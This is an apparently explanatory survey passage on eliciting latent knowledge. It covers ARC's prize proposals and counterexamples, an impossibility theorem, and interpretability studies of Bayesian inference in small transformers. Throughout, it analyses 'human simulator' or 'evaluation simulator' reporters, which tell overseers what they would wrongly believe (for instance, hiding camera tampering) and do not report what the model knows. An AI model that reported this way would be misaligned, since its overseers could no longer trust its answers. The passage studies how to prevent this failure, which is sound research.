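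### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *ELK prize results* reported 197 proposals, 32 prizewinners and $274,000 in awards. The winning proposals overcame the counterexamples published by then, but the Center still had a counterexample to each family of winners.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, won a prize for a proposal that uses the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The trainer picks a question and an answer other than the reporter's, which poses a counterfactual such as "what if nobody had tampered with the camera?" An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer, then recomputes everything downstream. People check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

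In the diamond network under the memory-corrupting action, the direct translator reads the tampering node, so changing its answer means setting that node to "no". The recomputed video then shows an empty pedestal with probability 98%, as it should. The human simulator reads only the action and the video, so changing its answer means editing one of those, which leaves everything upstream of the edit unchanged.

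The Alignment Research Center replied with a reporter that uses one fixed part of the predictor's state as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the human as before. If the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration into a description of the hypothetical case and simulates a human answering questions about that case. Altering the signal is a smaller change than a genuine intervention, so the algorithm selects it, and the answers all look sensible. This reply works only if the reporter can use different parts of the predictor for different inputs. The Center thinks the trainer has to allow that, because a predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place.

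Other entrants suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and extrapolating to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models, varying the quality of oversight during training and conditioning the model on that quality so that users can ask for a perfect evaluator's judgement at deployment. The Center's reply to the earlier proposals also applies here, because the model may learn only how the labels depend on the stated quality. No perfect evaluator produced any of the labels, so the data does not determine how the model will respond when asked for a perfect evaluator's judgement. This is a possible failure, and the argument does not show how often it would happen in practice.

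### An impossibility theorem

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) replaced the game with a proof about a whole class of training strategies. They used causal influence diagrams, which add decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal Bayesian network. A decision node represents a choice by the agent, and the arrows into it show what the agent observes when it chooses. The agent's policy supplies the probabilities for this node. A utility node gives the score that the agent tries to maximise.

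In the vault example, the decision is the reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?". The evaluator node represents the best guess of whoever marks the answers. The utility is 1 if the answer matches this guess and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the utility, because the people marking the answers can't see the diamond itself. An honest agent gives the answer that is most probable in its own model, given what it observes. An "evaluation simulator", a more general version of the human simulator, gives the evaluator's answer.

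The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the evaluator is never mistaken under the training conditions but is mistaken under some others. Second, the training strategy is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally under the training conditions, meaning that it could output any of them. It follows that the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof has three steps:

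1. Compare two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Under the training conditions these coincide, so the same policies are optimal for both.
2. Take an agent that matches the evaluator as well as possible under all conditions. It is optimal in training for either goal, so an indifferent strategy may output it.
3. Under the conditions where the evaluator is mistaken, this agent repeats the mistake, even though its own model favours the right answer.

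For example, when the action is ordinary, a guard who watches the video and a reporter who knows what the predictor knows always have the same best guess. But when the action corrupts the memory and the screen shows a diamond, the guard's best guess is "yes" and the reporter's is "no".

A companion theorem shows that if the agent can predict mistakes in the training labels, and some further technical conditions hold, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. This agrees with Christiano and colleagues' point that label errors favour the human simulator.

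The main theorem relies heavily on the indifference assumption, which says that training does not favour any solution over others that fit the data equally well. Real training does favour some, and if it happened to favour honest ones, the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues prove only that such a training strategy cannot guarantee honesty, not that it will usually fail.

The theorem also does not rule out strategies that inspect a model's internals. In this framework, an agent is a rule that assigns a policy to each set of conditions, with no description of how it computes its answers. A penalty on complexity, computation time or the use of late nodes depends on how the reporter computes its answers. If such a penalty favoured the direct translator, the strategy would no longer be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a network's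 internal workings, to provide feedback, but leave this to future work.

They also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of these variables. The failure in their theorem therefore doesn't depend on difficulty translating between two ontologies.

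## Whether neural networks reason like Bayesian networks

### Why Christiano and colleagues use a model they do not believe

In every counterexample so far, the predictor and the human both do inference in a Bayesian network. Christiano and colleagues do not expect real AIs or people to work this way. They expect a trained model to be messier, and it might rely on rough correlations, use different models for different situations, reason by deduction, or learn new things while it computes an answer. An earlier draft of their paper also covered predictors that reason in formal logic, but as far as they could tell, such cases did not affect the analysis.

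Eliciting Latent Knowledge defends treating the predictor as a Bayesian network on the grounds that such a predictor is possible, which is all the paper's worst-case standard requires. A method that fails in this toy case therefore has no worst-case guarantee, but the failure does not show that the method would fail on any model that someone has actually trained.

Eliciting Latent Knowledge also says that a realistic predictor would probably use something like Bayesian inference alongside other strategies, so a method for eliciting its knowledge would face the difficulties of the toy case and others. Experiments on trained networks can test this prediction.

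Finally, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says it would be strange if a method worked on messy predictors but failed on a tidy one. It suggests that messiness would probably, at most, delay the failure until models were larger. For instance, a method that works on Bayesian networks with up to 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy AI with up to 10¹², because most of the AI's parameters would not belong to one big model in which it does inference.

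This last step is the weakest, because a method can depend on a feature of real networks that the toy case lacks. In the Game of Life, the complexity penalty fails because the direct translator must specify a pattern of cells for each object. If training tends to make networks represent human concepts simply, the direct translator would be short, and the same penalty could select it.

### A version without named nodes

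In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues replace the predictor's Bayesian network with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that describes each situation by a list of numbers, z. It has three learned parts:

- a prior, p(z | before, action), which gives the probability of each z from the earlier footage and the action;
- a posterior, p(z | before, action, after), which also uses the later footage;
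- a decoder, p(after | z), which predicts the later footage from z alone.

Training draws z from the posterior and minimises

loss = −log p(after | z) + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term is large when z predicts the later footage badly. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. It penalises explanations that the model would not have expected beforehand. (The appendix's pseudocode draws z from the prior instead, which looks like a slip. Training could then make the posterior identical to the prior, and z would contain nothing learned from the later footage.)

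The reporter answers questions about the world that z describes. A direct translator would have to find how z, a list of numbers, represents the diamond, while a human simulator would decode z into a video and work out what a person would conclude from it. Each z describes one possible world, so getting a probability requires answering the same question for many draws of z.

Formally, this is still a Bayesian network. The model generates the numbers in z one at a time, each depending on all the earlier ones, so each number is a parent of every later one. But because almost no arrows are missing, one can learn almost nothing about the world from the graph, and no single number has to stand for the diamond or the camera. The penalties on the reporter can still be used. For example, to discourage the reporter from using late parts of the computation, the trainer gives it only the random numbers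 from which the model generates z and penalizes it for rebuilding anything else it needs. Christiano and colleagues believe that essentially the same counterexamples apply here.

### Matching the right probabilities

The claim that a neural network reasons like a Bayesian network can mean that its outputs match those of Bayesian inference, that its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encode the probabilities of latent variables, or that its internal parts correspond to separate variables, connected the way arrows connect nodes in a Bayesian network. A reporter that reads the predictor's state needs the activations to encode the relevant probabilities, and the translation in the toy case also assumes that the predictor's parts correspond to separate variables.

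There is good evidence that a neural network's outputs can match those of exact Bayesian inference, at least on small problems. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on problems whose exact answers they could calculate. One problem used hidden Markov models, which are Bayesian networks in which a hidden state changes step by step and produces a visible symbol at each step. Every sequence came from a new random model with five hidden states. The transformer was given that model's probability tables first and then had to do the inference. On average, its predictions had a KL divergence of only about 0.0001 from the exact ones.

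In another problem, the transformer had to guess a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs as the pairs appeared one by one. After 15 pairs, the correct probability for each of the five remaining outputs is 20%. Memorising could not help, because training used only 100,000 of the about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. Here the divergence was about 0.0008.

This happens because of the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the item that actually came next. The predictor with the lowest average loss gives exact Bayesian probabilities, so any network with enough capacity and data should move towards them, however it works inside. Architecture still matters, since simpler networks of similar size missed the exact answers by orders of magnitude. But a good match on outputs is weak evidence about internal form, and Agarwal and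 colleagues describe their exact-inference result as a statement about the input-output function.

### A common cause inside a small transformer

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, examined the internal computation of small transformers. Their data come from three Bayesian networks, or contexts, each with a parent X and two children, Y₁ and Y₂. Each variable is either + or −. X takes each value half the time, and each child independently copies X with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Each context has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. The transformers saw long sequences of these symbols in groups of three, with the order inside each group shuffled, so a symbol's position did not reveal its variable.

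Each child that shows + multiplies the odds that X is + by p/(1 − p), and each child that shows − divides them by the same amount. In terms of log-odds, a child adds or subtracts λ = log(p/(1 − p)). The exact answers are:

| p | X is +, given one child + | X is +, given both children + | X is +, given children that disagree | Second child is +, given first child + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 84.5% | 50% | 58% |
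| 0.8 | 80% | 94.1% | 50% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 98.8% | 50% | 82% |

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Each transformer's training left out the task of predicting X from both children in one of three contexts, and each context was held out for 15 transformers. A transformer could learn how to combine two children from the other two contexts, but then had to do so with symbols it had never practised combining. The results come from the version in each training run whose answers on fresh data were closest to the exact Bayesian answers.

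On the held-out cases, the KL divergence from the exact answer was about ten times the overall divergence, but far below that of a random baseline. The transformers had also learned the independences in the graph. When X was visible, changing one child hardly affected the prediction for the other. Changing X shifted that prediction by an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the correct average shift was 0.60.

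The computation behind these predictions has three steps:

1. Each symbol's internal code has one component for the variable and another for its value.
2. An attention layer roughly averages the codes of the symbols seen so far. Two children that are both + give the same value component as one, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke call the resulting direction the belief coordinate. It takes only three values: positive, negative and zero.
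3. A final normalisation step rescales the activations to a standard size. The variable components of the three codes sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. The activations are therefore smaller after two symbols than after one, and rescaling them magnifies the belief. This raises the log-odds from about λ towards 2λ.

In the held-out context, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so when two children agreed, the transformers were less certain than they should have been.

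To check that the transformers actually use the belief coordinate, Mohammadpour and Franke changed it by hand in all 135 combinations of transformer and context. After one child, adding one unit of belief shifted the log-odds of X by slightly less than λ. After two children the shift was larger, by almost exactly the factor that the normalisation step predicts. The prediction for the unseen child moved as well, and closely followed Bayes' rule, which requires

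2P(Y₂ = +) − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2P(X = +) − 1)

For example, if p is 0.8, raising the probability of X to 94.1% should raise the probability of the second child to 76.5%. The fit was best for p = 0.9.

This is strong evidence that these activations encode the probability of a latent variable and that the transformers use it. The evidence for separate variables and arrows is more mixed. Variables and values have their own directions in the symbols' codes, but the transformer computes its predictions of X and Y₂ from the same coordinate, rather than first computing X and then deriving Y₂ from it. Mohammadpour and Franke point out that their data can't determine the exact causal role of X. The chain Y₁ → X → Y₂ can produce the same probabilities as a common cause, Y₁ ← X → Y₂, much as Fire → Smoke can produce the same probabilities as Smoke → Fire.

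The mechanism also shows how a reporter could err even when the right information is present. With p at 0.8, a reporter that read only the belief coordinate could not tell a probability of 80% from one of 94%, because the difference appears only at the normalisation step.

Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models, and only suggest that such models may generalise in a similar way. Their setup also differs from the vault because X, the latent variable, appears in the training data and so gave the transformers plenty of direct evidence about it, whereas the footage never shows the true location of a diamond behind a faked picture. They suggest that later work study variables that are never observed.

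### Separate variables and explaining away

A common cause and two children are too few variables to show whether a neural network represents many variables separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five hidden processes into a single stream of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes. Tracking their joint state takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes two numbers each, or ten in total.

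The trained transformers represented each process in its own set of directions, at right angles to the others, even when they had ample room for the joint version. About ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activations, compared with 135 for the joint version.

Tracking processes separately loses no information as long as they are independent given the symbols seen so far. The diamond network doesn't meet this condition, because R (the diamond is in the room) and T (tampering) depend on each other once the video shows a diamond. Suppose a neural network stored only their separate probabilities, 99.95% for R and 1.05% for T. If the guard then found the pedestal empty, the network would have no way to raise the probability of T to 100%, because it would not have stored the dependence between R and T that explaining away requires.

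Shai and colleagues tested data with similar dependencies. The transformers first learned the separate version, which was somewhat less accurate, and added more dimensions only later in training. So a real predictor might keep good estimates of individual variables without representing the full joint distribution that the toy case assumes.

Those experiments fitted formulas to activations, while *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) also changed the activations. Its data come from two simulated agents that respond to each other's actions. The transformer's beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of its activations, and linear formulas recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers then replaced the transformer's belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This closed about 98%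 of the gap between the transformer's original prediction and the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. The replacement did not work for every pair of agents they tried.

Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Finding separate beliefs in a network therefore shows that the network uses a convenient division, but not that the world has those parts. The division can also fail when the observer sees less detail, because merging some symbols can make the two beliefs depend on each other and require the network to use more dimensions. A camera gives a coarse view of a room, so a predictor trained on video may have less reason to keep its variables separate.

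### What weights can do and what training finds

A transformer can run Pearl's message-passing algorithm. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) constructed weights that make each layer carry out one round of the algorithm, with a computer-checked proof. The attention step fetches the beliefs of a node's neighbours, and the next step adds their log-odds.

The paper's title is based on a broader theorem that any transformer using the sigmoid function, whatever its weights, performs a weighted form of message passing on some graph. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" because it builds the graph from the transformer's own computation, with input positions as nodes and attention weights as links. The theorem holds even for random weights, so we cannot infer from it what training produces. The nodes are positions in a text and need not correspond to anything like a diamond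 or a camera. The layers in the theorem also convert beliefs to log-odds before adding them, which a standard layer does not do.

In a small experiment, Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters to take the probability table of a random two-variable graph and give the probability of each variable. On 2,000 new graphs its average error was 0.00075. Coppola concludes that training finds the message-passing weights, but the reported figures compare only outputs. With two variables, each probability is the sum of two table entries divided by the sum of all four, and a network could learn that formula without passing any messages. Coppola also proves that a network giving exact answers on every input must have the message-passing weights, but this theorem applies to the special layers, and the trained transformer's answers were approximate.

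Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, derives a looser correspondence between attention and message passing, but starts by assuming that transformers do inference on a graph of pairwise links. When Fu's experiments group words by how similar their final activations are, the parts of a phrase such as "cleaned up" end up close together. This result is compatible with many other accounts of what a transformer does.

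### Good predictions from the wrong model

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the data around a small set of hidden variables. Planetary motion is a harder test, because a network can predict it well without the variables a physicist would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which should be easy for a network that already uses Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

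They found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained a network further on many small tasks whose answers depended only on the board position, and checked which positions it treated alike. It tended to treat positions alike when they had the same legal next moves, even if the boards were different.

The same tendency could lead a predictor in the vault example to skip R when T is true, as Wentworth warned. But the test measures how a network generalises after further training, so its activations could still represent the board or the force.

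*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits partly to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the transformer had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly (R² of 0.86), and without reliable distances it could not work out a force that depends on distance.

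Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. A transformer given a long stretch of an orbit then learned to fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did. When they restricted the transformer to the most recent positions, its activations represented Newtonian forces instead.

So the same data can produce different latent variables, depending on a design choice unrelated to the questions people will later ask. A reporter could read the force directly from the Newtonian network but would have to calculate it when using the ellipse-fitting one.

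### Mappings that fit any network

Finding a variable inside a network requires a mapping from activations to variables, and researchers can find almost anything if the mapping is flexible enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. The algorithm is a graph without cycles, like a Bayesian network, except that each variable's parents fully determine its value. The mapping assigns part of the activations to each variable. Researchers then copy the part for one variable from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

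Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. They also showed this in practice using language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With a flexible enough mapping, the models matched an algorithm for the task 100% of the time.

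The problem disappears if the mapping has to be linear, and the work on belief states by Shai and colleagues and Ehrlich and colleagues relies on linear mappings. But Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a linear mapping could miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

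A reporter's translation from the predictor's state to the human's variables is a mapping of this kind. Christiano and colleagues foresaw the difficulty when they discussed interpretability. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, finding it would be fairly easy. But if a human concept is a very complicated function of the activations, a reporter can make up the structure that people are looking for. Sutter and colleagues' experiments are somewhat encouraging because simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match as a language model's training progressed. A simple mapping is thus better evidence of what a network has learned than a complicated one. This is a reason to penalise complexity in a reporter, though that penalty fails in the Game of Life.
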